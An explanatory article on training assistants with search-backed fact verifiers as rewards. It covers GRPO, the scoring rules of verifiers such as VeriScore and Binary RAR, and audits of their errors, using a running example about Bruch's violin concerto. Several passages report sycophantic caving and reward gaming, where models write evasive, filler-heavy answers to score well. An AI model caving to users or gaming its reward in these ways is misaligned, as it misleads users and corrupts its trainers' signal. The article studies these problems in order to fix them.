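# Search-backed fact checkers as a training reward for holding or withdrawing factual claims under challenge

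## Why factual disagreements are hard to reward automatically

Users often dispute the factual answers that assistants such as ChatGPT give. An assistant should keep a correct claim when a user merely objects, and withdraw a wrong one. But language models, the programs behind these assistants, often change a correct answer to match the user's view, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers can try to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies, each reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can work out the score because it can check who is right, but most factual claims can't be checked this way. The nearest substitute is a verifier, a system that splits an answer into separate claims, searches for evidence and uses a language model to judge each claim against the text it found.

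### Four outcomes and two kinds of objection

Suppose a user asks who wrote the Violin Concerto No. 1 in G minor, Op. 26. The assistant names Max Bruch, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right." Bruch did write it, so the assistant should keep its answer. If it had named Tchaikovsky, the same reply should have led it to reconsider and change its answer to Bruch. The wording of the objection doesn't show which case applies.

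| First answer | Assistant keeps it | Assistant changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Right (Bruch) | right and held | right and abandoned (caving) |
| Wrong (Tchaikovsky) | wrong and held | wrong and corrected (correcting) |

A correction succeeds only if the new answer is right. An assistant that changes its answer from Tchaikovsky to Brahms has not improved it if Brahms is also wrong. The assistant can also abstain, for instance by saying that it does not know. This does less harm than giving a wrong answer, but if the original answer was right, the user loses it.

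A reward that punished caving alone would favour a model that never changes its answer. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) therefore counts caving and correcting together. If a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly, caves on a share *k* of those and corrects a share *c* of the rest, then a challenge changes its accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. One small model, Qwen3-4B, initially answered 66.0% of multiple-choice questions correctly. When allowed a full reply to "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it caved on 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, for a net gain of 5.7 points. In a setting where the model had to respond without reasoning first, Lee also adjusted its internal activations to make it keep its answers. Caving fell from 6.1% to zero, correcting fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change.

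The user's objection may also contain relevant information. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) separates bare challenges, which only assert disagreement ("I don't think that's right"), from evidence-bearing ones, which supply information relevant to the question. In its example of the second kind, a model that had named Tchaikovsky changes its answer to Bruch after reading an encyclopedia paragraph about Bruch's concerto. The assistant still has to weigh such information, because it can be false, as when a user quotes a misprinted concert programme. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) distinguishes six types of objection, including factual corrections, appeals to a source, and attacks on the assistant's competence, which give a fact checker nothing to look up.

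Even a bare challenge can be a little evidence against an answer, if users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. If an assistant is 90% sure that the answer is Bruch, and users object to 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, then by Bayes' rule an objection lowers the odds from 9:1 to 2.25:1, or about 69%. The assistant has reason to check again, but Bruch is still by far the best answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayesian updating as a standard for whether a change of answer was warranted, and defines factual sycophancy as moving towards the user's belief by more than the evidence justifies.

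### How a reward changes a model

A language model samples its replies from a probability distribution, so the same conversation can produce a firm answer on one run and an apology on the next. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the cycle for questions with checkable answers, in which training samples several answers, adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct ones more likely, and repeats, often with the same questions.

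*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies to one prompt, 64 in that work, and each reply earns a reward. The training then measures how far each reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Replies with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes four replies to the user who doubts Bruch. Three hold the claim and earn 1, and the fourth caves and earns 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each holding reply gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the caving reply −1.73. If all four cave, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small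 Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that GRPO learns from the spread of rewards within a group, regardless of how many replies are wrong. If a faulty checker rewarded only the one reply that caved, that reply would get +1.73 and have the strongest effect on training of the four.

Most versions add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It charges the model for drifting from the behaviour it had at the start, so that training maximises

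average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the price of drifting. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. The penalty limits how far a model will go to please a faulty reward. As Lambert reports, many developers of reasoning models have dropped it, partly because their rewards had become harder to over-optimise.

### Rewards learned from preferences

GRPO works with any source of reward, and for everyday conversation the reward has usually come from human preferences. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and use its output as the reward. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that people prefer one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert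 stresses that the learned reward is only a proxy for what users want, and that under enough optimisation it keeps rising while the quality of the replies peaks and then declines.

In a factual dispute, the danger is that people like being agreed with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how this preference passes from the comparisons into the reward, and then into the model. They start from the ideal solution to the objective above, which multiplies each reply's original probability by *e* to the power of reward/β and rescales the results to sum to one. In the Bruch example, assume there are only two possible replies, one holding and one conceding. If the model initially concedes 20% of the time, the reward model scores the concession one point higher, and β is 0.5, then the odds of conceding rise by a factor of *e*², about 7.4, and the model ends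 up conceding 65% of the time. When optimisation is weak, the direction of change depends on whether agreeing or correcting replies have the higher average reward. When it is strong, a few agreeable replies with very high scores can make the model agree more often even if correcting replies score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions from factual benchmarks, added a mistaken belief held by the user, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user's message was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Drawing more candidate replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts,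 but rarer on the majority, where correcting replies scored higher. The mathematics assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, which no real training run has.

One proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for any reply that agrees with a false belief. To apply it, the trainer must know that the belief is false. Otherwise, an assistant that gives up a correct answer would receive the same penalty as one that gives up a wrong answer.

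### What a program can check

A verifiable reward supplies that knowledge by calculation. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must add the prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final number from the reply and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77 and 0 if it doesn't. For code, a program runs the model's function on inputs with known results, such as checking whether a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the tenth number.

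The same check works unchanged in a dispute, and the trainer doesn't have to classify the user's objection. If the user doubts the 77, the program reads the final number in the model's second reply and rewards the model if that number is 77. A model that moves from 67 to 77 gets the same reward as one that says 77 both times, and one that abandons 77 or sticks with a wrong number gets nothing.

Such checks also have faults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that matching final answers can reject a correct solution because its format is unexpected, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that code can pass weak tests without being correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* accepts an imperfect reward as long as optimising it improves the real task, and a verifier for facts should be held to the same standard.

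Short factual questions are nearly as easy to check automatically as mathematics when a reference answer, called the gold answer, is fixed in advance. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) counts exact matching and F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference, among the checks that a program can carry out. If the gold answer is "Max Bruch", a program can grade most replies about Op. 26. It has trouble with a reply such as "You may well be right, although some sources do name Max Bruch", which contains the gold answer but no longer asserts it. A trainer can avoid this by requiring a final answer in a fixed place. The question may also be ambiguous. Ma and colleagues' example asks only for the composer of "Violin Concerto No. 1", without a key or opus number, and Prokofiev and Shostakovich each wrote one. Grading against "Max Bruch" would reject a defensible reply that named either of them.

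Open conversation has no gold answer to grade against. An assistant asked for a paragraph on Bruch's first violin concerto may write that Bruch revised the work with help from the violinist Joseph Joachim, that Joachim gave the premiere in Bremen in 1868, and that it is the most seductive of the great German violin concertos. The user objects that the premiere took place in 1866. Both dates are defensible, because Bruch conducted the first version in April 1866 and Joachim introduced the revised one in January 1868. A good reply would explain this, but an answer key prepared in advance probably wouldn't cover the dispute. Whether the concerto is the most seductive is a matter of taste that no search can settle.

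Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that the two standard kinds of reward are unsuitable for long factual answers. No program can check such answers accurately and consistently, human checking is slow and expensive, and a language model that judges them unaided is liable to invent facts itself. Checking correctness also leaves out much of what makes a reply good. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model trained on questions from many fields scored 35.1 on a test of open-ended answers when the reward checked only its final answer, and 47.8 when a reward model scored replies to the same kind of questions. An assistant that holds its claim about Bruch should also explain itself and stay civil, so a factual reward would probably need to be combined with a preference-based one.

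### What a substitute would have to do

A search-backed verifier can score many thousands of replies without a person marking each one, as a unit test can, but its score depends on the text the search returns and on a model's judgment of that text. Finding and judging the evidence should be easy for the claim that Bruch wrote Op. 26. For the claim that Otto von Königslow played the solo part at the first performance, the search may return nothing useful, and the verifier may reject a true statement. It may also accept a mistake that many websites have copied, because "supported" means only that the verifier judged the claim to follow from the retrieved evidence.

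A verifier can replace an automatic check only if it is accurate on the claims that users dispute. High average accuracy over whole answers is weak evidence of that, because a long answer contains many statements that nobody would dispute.

A verifier's errors also must not favour one side of the dispute. Suppose two verifiers each judge 90% of claims correctly, on a set where half the claims are true. The first errs equally often on true and false claims, so it rejects one true claim in ten. The second errs only on true claims, so it rejects one in five. If the reward follows the verdict, the second verifier discourages the model from holding a correct claim twice as often as the first, even though both are equally accurate. A verifier that erred mostly on false claims would teach the model to hold on to its mistakes.

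A model in training will also drift towards whatever scores well. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of its claims that passed, it wrote shorter and less detailed answers. In an early experiment, the model answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and many correct facts about immigration law. After a challenge, a model could similarly retreat from "Bruch wrote it" to "it is one of the most popular works for solo violin", which is true and easy to support but does not answer the user. A KL penalty can slow this drift, and the reasons for dropping it in mathematics do not apply to a reward that a model can satisfy so easily.

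Finally, the verifier has to be fast enough to score every reply the model samples. VeriScore, the fact-checking system that Chen and colleagues started from, took about two minutes per response. At that rate, checking a GRPO group of 64 replies one after another would take more than two hours. They cut the average to below five seconds, or about five minutes for the same group, by running the claim extraction, searches and judgments in parallel.

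## How a search-backed verifier scores an answer

Most verifiers for long answers derive from the one in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023). Such a verifier splits the answer into claims, makes each claim understandable on its own, searches for evidence, judges each claim, and combines the verdicts into one number. Later systems changed all of these steps, and the changes affect which answers score well.

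Take an invented answer to a question about Bruch's concerto:

> Max Bruch wrote the Violin Concerto No. 1 in G minor and conducted its first performance in 1866, with Otto von Königslow as soloist. He then revised it with help from Joseph Joachim, who introduced the new version in Leipzig. It has three movements and is a joy to hear.

Joachim actually introduced the revised concerto in Bremen. Königslow was the soloist in 1866, but suppose that the search results don't mention him. A verifier would then reach these verdicts:

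| Claim | True? | Search results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Max Bruch wrote the Violin Concerto No. 1 in G minor | yes | confirm it | supported |
| 2. Bruch conducted the concerto's first performance in 1866 | yes | confirm it | supported |
| 3. Otto von Königslow was the soloist at that performance | yes | no mention | not supported |
| 4. Joseph Joachim helped Bruch to revise the concerto | yes | confirm it | supported |
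| 5. Joachim introduced the revised concerto in Leipzig | no | give Bremen | not supported |
| 6. The concerto has three movements | yes | confirm it | supported |

### Extracting the claims

Min and colleagues split answers into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information, because a whole sentence can mix supported and unsupported information. In their study, 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did. The second sentence of the Bruch answer does too, so a verifier that judged it as a unit would have to fail the correct statement about Joachim's help along with the mistake about Leipzig.

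FActScore checked biographies against Wikipedia. It could leave pronouns alone because it looked only in the article about the biography's subject. A web search for "It has three movements" finds nothing useful until "it" becomes "Bruch's Violin Concerto No. 1". SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues released in 2024, therefore uses one extra model call per claim to replace vague references and another to discard claims that are irrelevant to the question. When Song, Kim and Iyyer tested these steps in *VERISCORE* (2024), SAFE discarded 11% of 211 claims, but 58% of the discarded claims were relevant. Their own system, VeriScore, avoids both extra calls by giving the extracting model each sentence with the question and a few neighbouring sentences, so the model can write self-contained claims from the start.

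VeriScore also ignores anything a search couldn't settle, such as opinions, advice and fiction. It keeps only claims about a single event or state, along with the details that identify it. In the Bruch answer, it would skip "a joy to hear", which FActScore and SAFE would extract as a seventh claim and probably mark as unsupported.

Splitting an answer too finely also distorts the score. Song and colleagues saw SAFE split one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, the first of which was "Longwood House is a place." If an extractor added "Max Bruch was a composer" and "The Violin Concerto No. 1 is a violin concerto" to the six claims above, the supported share would rise from 4/6 to 6/8 without any change in the answer. Other statements are hard to split. A source may confirm that Joachim played the concerto and that it became famous, but neither fact shows that he made it famous.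 Causal claims like this are common in explanations, and verifiers often mark them unsupported because they lack direct evidence.

The designers built these extractors for single answers, and a reply to a challenge is harder to process. If the user doubts that Bruch wrote the concerto and the assistant answers "Yes, I'm sure", the reply alone contains no claim to extract, so the verifier needs the earlier turns to identify what the assistant is sure of. Extraction can also remove hedges. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) instructed their extractor to turn phrases such as "may be" and "might be" into plain factual claims where documentation exists. Under that instruction, an assistant that retreats to "It may have been Bruch" could get the same credit as one that says "It was Bruch."

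### Searching and judging

FActScore's automatic version retrieves passages from Wikipedia and gives them to a language model with the claim and the question "True or False?" It compares the probabilities the model gives the two words. SAFE sends a series of Google queries for each claim, and a model writes each new query based on the earlier results. VeriScore uses the claim as its only query and takes the title, link and snippet from up to ten results.

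Since VeriScore doesn't open the pages, it can miss evidence that the search has already found. One claim about Google's Angular software failed because the confirming notice was at the bottom of the page, outside the snippet. But reading further doesn't always help. Song and colleagues rechecked 15 claims that annotators had found inconclusive. Two were too vague to check, and reading the full page settled only the Angular claim. Extra searching on the remaining 12 found only a weak contradiction of one claim.

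VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the search results support every part of it and none contradicts any part. Claim 5 therefore fails because it names the wrong city, even though Joachim did introduce the revised concerto. A claim can also fail because sources disagree. Published accounts date Joachim's performance to both 5 and 7 January 1868, so a search to check either date could return one result that supports the claim and another that contradicts it. VeriScore would call that claim inconclusive and give it no credit.

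Min and colleagues set this problem aside in FActScore by assuming that sources don't conflict, that nobody could reasonably debate whether a source supports a claim, and that all claims matter equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later version that runs on open models, keeps all three and states that support "has to be undebatable". Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but a dispute about the date of Joachim's performance does not.

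### Turning verdicts into a score

FActScore's score for one answer is its factual precision:

precision = *S* / *T*

where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all extracted claims. The Bruch answer gets 4/6, or 67%, although five of its six claims are true. A model's overall score is the average over the questions it answers. Abstentions don't enter the average, so a model can raise its score by declining the questions it finds hard. For this reason Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate beside the score. In their test ChatGPT scored 58% but declined 14% of requests for a biography, whereas InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 42% and almost never declined.

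Weighting all claims equally works poorly when a user disputes one of them. If the user persuaded the assistant to credit the concerto to Brahms, and the other verdicts stayed the same, precision would fall from 4/6 to 3/6. Getting the number of movements wrong would lower precision by the same amount. A trainer therefore has to check the verdict on the disputed claim to know whether the assistant gave it up, because the average doesn't show which claims failed.

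Precision also takes no account of how much an answer leaves out. "Max Bruch wrote it" is a single supported claim and scores 100%. SAFE added a measure of recall, which VeriScore adopted:

recall at *K* = the smaller of *S*/*K* and 1

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here *K* is the number of supported claims that earns full recall, and F1@*K* is zero if no claim has support. As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, the formula simplifies to

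F1@*K* = 2*S* / (*T* + *K*)

For the Bruch answer this is 8/(6 + *K*). Song and colleagues used *K* = 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations, which gives 47%. They used *K* = 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long, detailed answers, and that gives 21%. With *K* = 4 the same answer would score 80%.

Nobody knows how many facts a good answer should contain, so *K* is largely a convention. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that the models in their comparison produced on each kind of task. Adding a few wordy models to the comparison can therefore lower the other models' scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure but sets *K* to the median number of supported claims. *FactAlign* (2024) fixes *K* at 100. *HalluLens* (2025) gives SAFE scores for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 with *K* = 64 and 66.4 with *K* = 178. Chen, Kulikov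 and colleagues call *K* a "semi-arbitrary constant" and report the number of supported claims instead.

In a training reward, *K* would also determine how much the reward favors guessing. Under the simplified formula, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of finding support is above *S*/(*T* + *K*), which is half the current F1@*K*. With *K* = 32, the Bruch answer would gain from any extra claim with more than about an 11% chance of support. With *K* = 4, the answer already has full recall, so an extra claim would need about a 69% chance of support.

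Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a reward that replaces precision with *S*/(*T* + 1), which doesn't require *K*. They added the 1 to prevent division by zero, but it also slightly favours longer answers. A single supported claim scores 1/2, and twenty supported claims score 20/21. A reply without claims, such as "Yes, I'm sure", scores 0.

### When the evidence is missing

A claim can fail because the evidence contradicts it or because the search found nothing decisive. Song and colleagues asked annotators to compare 320 claims with the search results for each, and the annotators judged 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because there were so few contradicted claims, Song and colleagues merged the last two groups as "unsupported". The evidence contradicted only one in sixteen of the 144 claims that fail under this rule.

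Direct conflicts were more common when Min and colleagues checked 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a search-based assistant, against Wikipedia. In 43% of cases, a specific sentence contradicted the claim. In another 23%, the annotators had to infer an error from the whole page, often because it left out something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. That inference is reasonable for an actor's films, which a biography usually lists, but weaker for the soloist at a first performance in 1866.

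Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), by contrast, does not penalize missing evidence. Chen, Asai and colleagues instruct a language model to check the whole reply for contradictions with up to eight retrieved passages. A reply earns 1 if the model finds none and 0 if it finds any. Under the instructions, a reply can earn 1 even if it includes information absent from the passages, as long as nothing conflicts with them. "I don't know" also earns 1. The researchers also tried a version of VeriScore that measures the share of claims without a contradiction, which is the third score below.

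The table applies these rules to the Bruch answer and three variants. In the last variant, the assistant wrongly names Ferdinand David, another German violinist of the period, as the soloist in 1866, and the search results again don't mention who played.

| Answer | True claims | Precision | F1@11 | Share not contradicted | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 6 | 67% | 47% | 83% | 0 |
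| Leipzig corrected to Bremen | 6 of 6 | 83% | 59% | 100% | 1 |
| Bremen, soloist left out | 5 of 5 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 1 |
| Bremen, David as soloist | 5 of 6 | 83% | 59% | 100% | 1 |

Every score rises when the assistant corrects Leipzig to Bremen, because the search found evidence about the city. It found none about the name, so no score distinguishes Königslow from David. A rule that requires support rejects both names, including the true one, while a rule that looks for contradictions accepts both, including the wrong one. Which rule does less damage depends on how many of the claims without evidence are true.

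If a user objects to Königslow as the soloist and suggests David, an assistant that switches to David gets the same score as one that keeps Königslow, whichever rule the trainer uses. Under a support rule, a reply that names no soloist scores highest. Under Binary RAR, all three replies score 1, so a group of them provides no learning signal for GRPO.

Because the mark is all-or-nothing, a reply that repeats the mistake about Leipzig when the user is disputing who wrote the concerto earns 0 whether it holds to Bruch or switches to Brahms. Longer replies are more likely to contain such a mistake. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of contradicting the evidence, a reply with six claims would pass 74% of the time and one with thirty claims only 21%. A trainer could reduce both problems by asking for short replies that address only the disputed point.

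### Time and cost

*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports how many steps VeriScore needs to check claims separately. For an average response of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore made 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge the results. This took about 100 seconds, four-fifths of it in the language models, and the searches cost less than two cents.

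Searching is still far cheaper than human checking, for which Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on roughly 4,000 prompts with four replies each. Checking all 16,000 replies at those rates would cost about $280 in searches, or $64,000 in annotators' pay. Computing power is the larger expense for an automatic verifier. To check each response in under five seconds, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 32 high-end graphics processors. They used 40 processors to train the model and sample its replies.

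Binary RAR saves time by judging the whole reply in one call and by collecting its evidence beforehand. For each training prompt, Chen, Asai and colleagues ran a Google search based on a reference response and stored up to ten web pages, discarding prompts with fewer than three. During training, the verifier searches only those stored pages. Binary RAR processed two to four times as many replies as a VeriScore reward in the same time. But in a dispute, the user may raise something that the stored pages don't cover. If the assistant then adopts a false suggestion, such as David as the soloist, Binary RAR is likely to find no contradiction and pass the reply. A trainer could avoid this by searching again for whatever the user brings up, but verification would be slower.

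VeriFastScore still gives each claim a separate verdict, but it produces all the verdicts in a single pass. It runs one search per sentence, then gives the response and all the snippets to a small fine-tuned model, which lists every claim with its verdict. This cut the models' time from 83 to 9.5 seconds per response and the search time from 21.4 to 13.5 seconds. Its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. GPT-4o, given three worked examples but no fine-tuning, reached only 0.33 on the same task and extracted no claims from 29% of the responses.

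Rajendhran and colleagues still consider VeriFastScore slow for training because it has to write out the whole list, so they tried a scoring head, an added layer that converts the model's internal state directly into a score. They abandoned it after the best version was 75% accurate on the responses it had trained on, 55% on a validation set and 45% on the test set. It may have learned superficial features of the training responses rather than how to compare a response with evidence. Even an accurate scoring head would be hard to use for disputes, because one score for the whole reply doesn't show whether the model held or withdrew the challenged claim.

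### Verifiers that learn to search

VeriScore searches once per claim, using the claim itself as the query, however awkwardly worded. Newer verifiers choose each search based on what they have already found. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a verifier for the long reports that AI research agents write. The verifier reads the entire report for context, plans both broad searches and specific questions, and continues until it has enough evidence or reaches its budget. A lighter version checks related claims together so that they can share evidence. *ToE* (2026) trains the searching model itself with GRPO. The model picks sources to suit the type of claim, such as historical or scientific, and may search up to five times.

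He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, used GRPO to train the judging as well as the searching. Their model receives a claim, writes a plan, and searches a fixed collection of texts up to three times. It then returns a label (support, refute or not enough information) and a list of the passages it relied on. A program compares both with reference answers:

reward = label score × validity weight + evidence score + format score

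A correct label scores 2 and a wrong one scores 0. The evidence score is the number of passages that appear in both the model's list and the reference list, divided by the number that appear in either list. Following the required format adds 1. When the correct label is "support" or "refute", the validity weight is 1 if the model found all the reference passages, 0.5 if it found more than half but not all, and 0 otherwise. When the correct label is "not enough information", the weight is 1.

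Suppose refuting the Leipzig claim takes two passages, one about Joachim's part in the premiere and one about its location. A model that answers "refute" and cites both earns 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A model that gives the same answer but cites only one passage has not found more than half the evidence, so it earns 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Because of this weighting, a lucky guess earns less than an answer supported by evidence. Training of this kind raised joint accuracy on label and evidence by up to 30 percentage points.

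So Veri-R1 is itself trained with a verifiable reward, on claims that have gold labels and known evidence. The hope is that the skill carries over to claims that have neither. This is less certain for disputed facts because of how the training data was chosen. He et al. kept only the examples for which GPT-4o, given the evidence, returned exactly the right label and passages. About 70% passed, and the filter probably removed many of the ambiguous claims that people argue about. They also found that larger models tended to avoid the label "not enough information", which a verifier needs for claims like the one about Königslow.

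*From Verdict to Process* (2026) trains a verifier with a fourth label, for conflicting evidence. That label would suit the date of Joachim's performance, since published accounts give different dates. A trainer could then leave claims about the date out of training instead of marking either date as false.

Repeated searching slows verification further, because each query depends on the previous result and the searches for one claim can't run in parallel. For a GRPO group of 64 replies with 23 claims each, VeriScore needs 1,472 searches, and a verifier that searches three times per claim needs up to 4,416. But a dispute usually concerns one claim, so the verifier could check only that claim in each reply. This would take at most 192 searches, and fewer if many replies gave the same answer.

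## How accurate verifiers are and which way they err

When Wei and colleagues released SAFE in 2024, they compared it with crowdworkers whom Min and colleagues had paid to label about 16,000 claims from machine-written biographies. SAFE gave the same label as the crowdworkers 72% of the time. Wei and colleagues then researched a random 100 of the disagreements on the open web, and judged SAFE right in 76 cases and the crowdworkers right in 19. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowdworkers.

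The comparison favored SAFE. The crowdworkers had worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE and its referees could search the whole web. Wei and colleagues also researched only the disagreements, so they could not detect mistakes that SAFE shared with the crowdworkers. If the two sides were right wherever they agreed, SAFE's accuracy would be 0.72 + 0.76 × 0.28, or 93%, and every shared mistake would lower that figure. Song and colleagues also object that the test used only biographies.

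A later audit let human labellers search as freely as the verifier. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three university students look up 786 claims from 18 biographies, and took the majority's answer as correct. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84% of the claims and FActScore on 70%. Zhao and colleagues' own verifier, which consults Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support, agreed on 89%. The students were unanimous on 87% of the claims. In a sample of 50 claims on which they disagreed, 24% of the disagreements came from plain mistakes, and most came from different readings of the claim, such as whether Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt" by defending it against invaders.

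People become less reliable as the claims get harder. For *DeepFact*, PhD-level specialists checked statements from AI-written research reports in their own fields. Hidden among these were statements with known answers, most of them altered to be false, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of them correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three further rounds of reviewing verdicts and arguments from increasingly capable AI verifiers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that AI annotators with fact-checking tools matched the reference labels for pairs of long factual answers more often than human annotators did. It suggests fatigue and time limits as reasons, and cites evidence that an assertive tone affects how many errors people perceive. When a verifier disagrees with a human label, the label may therefore be wrong.

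### What VeriScore accepts and rejects

An agreement rate doesn't show which way a verifier errs. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, measured VeriScore's errors in both directions while comparing several training methods. They drew 300 claims from the answers of six versions of a small Llama model, 200 from biographies and 100 from replies to other factual requests. VeriScore had passed half of them and failed the rest. Two of the authors labelled the claims independently, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. For each claim they read the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, and chose between "supported", "not supported" and "cannot tell from evidence".

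The two annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the claims they both labelled. Where they agreed, VeriScore gave the same verdict 84% of the time. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but on only 65% of those it rejected. The published percentages imply roughly these counts for the 203 claims on which the annotators agreed:

| | Annotators: supported | Annotators: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
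| VeriScore accepts | 118 | 4 |
| VeriScore rejects | 28 | 53 |

In the table, VeriScore rejected 28 of the 146 claims that the annotators found supported, a false rejection rate of 19%. It accepted 4 of the 57 that they found unsupported, a false acceptance rate of 7%.

The rates would differ in ordinary answers, because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims. In the untrained Llama model's biographies, VeriScore found an average of 27.6 claims per biography and accepted 12. If its verdicts are as reliable there as in the sample, it should have accepted about 5.5 of the 15.6 claims it rejected. The average biography would then contain about 17 supported claims, and VeriScore would be rejecting nearly a third of them.

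Like VeriScore's verdicts, these labels record whether the search results support a claim, not whether it is true. The annotators could not search further or use their own knowledge, and Amatya and colleagues counted "cannot tell" as unsupported. For the true but undocumented claim about Königslow, an annotator would choose "cannot tell", and VeriScore's rejection would count as correct. The 28 false rejections include only claims that VeriScore rejected even though the search results supported them, so they leave out true claims whose evidence the search missed. The 97% shows that VeriScore rarely marks a claim as supported when the search results don't support it, but the pages it relied on may be wrong.

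Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims. In one biography of the singer Mindy Smith, for example, VeriScore extracted bare song titles and marked them as supported. Amatya and colleagues also audited a language model that filters out claims irrelevant to the prompt. The model was right about 99% of the claims it kept and 55% of those it removed, so a trainer who used it to discourage filler would also discard many relevant facts.

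### Verifiers that err in the other direction

VeriFastScore, the faster system trained to imitate VeriScore, seems to err in the opposite direction, by accepting claims it should reject. Rajendhran and colleagues report that the paper's first author checked its verdicts on 401 claims from 21 responses and found 8.5% of them wrong. False acceptances made up 76% of those errors, or about 26 of 34, typically because a snippet partly matched the claim or concerned a similar person or event from another time or place. The difference between the systems may arise partly because VeriScore compares each claim with its own ten search results, while VeriFastScore reads the results for the whole response together, about 186 snippets on average, and so has many more chances to find a misleading match. The audits also differ, since a single person who could see the verdicts carried out this one.

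The same audit found that VeriFastScore left out some of the claims in 29% of the responses, an error that neither rate captures. In half of those cases, it extracted claims only from the last few sentences. If an assistant caved in its first sentence and then added background facts, VeriFastScore might never check that first sentence.

*DeepFact* compares several verifiers on the same 621 sentences from research reports, using the labels that the experts reached after the review rounds. It reports accuracy, precision and recall, from which we can estimate error rates. All the verifiers below ran on GPT-4.1. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that the researchers adapted to check claims, and DeepFact-Eval is their own verifier.

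| Verifier | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted | Model cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 59% | 20% | negligible |
| VeriScore | 63% | 23% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 1% | 78% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 12% | 23% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 11% | 44% | $0.21 |

SAFE and VeriScore are 56% and 53% accurate on this material, barely better than chance. They usually reject a claim when the search snippets don't directly confirm it, but the evidence for technical claims is often scattered through a paper. GPT-Researcher reads more widely and is 69% accurate, but it counts a page as support if the page is merely on the right topic. It would be a poor reward for teaching a model to withdraw mistakes, because it accepts nearly four out of five false claims.

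DeepFact-Eval's detailed questions about each document prevent most false rejections. Checking ten related claims together cuts the cost by four-fifths, and almost all the lost accuracy comes from accepting more unsupported claims. The comparison probably favours DeepFact-Eval, since the experts reviewed its verdicts in two of the three rounds that produced the labels. On SciFact, an outside set of scientific claims, it agreed with the existing labels 84.6% of the time. The researchers revised this figure to 94.7% after examining the disagreements, but as with SAFE, this method misses cases where the verifier and the labels are both wrong in the same way.

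In medicine, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, audited every claim that a verifier flagged as contradicting the guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then compared its claims with hand-checked records from four guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. It flagged 606 claims, counting repeats across runs and search settings. The researchers classified each one, and a practising internist confirmed the genuine errors:

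| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine error | 284 | 47% |
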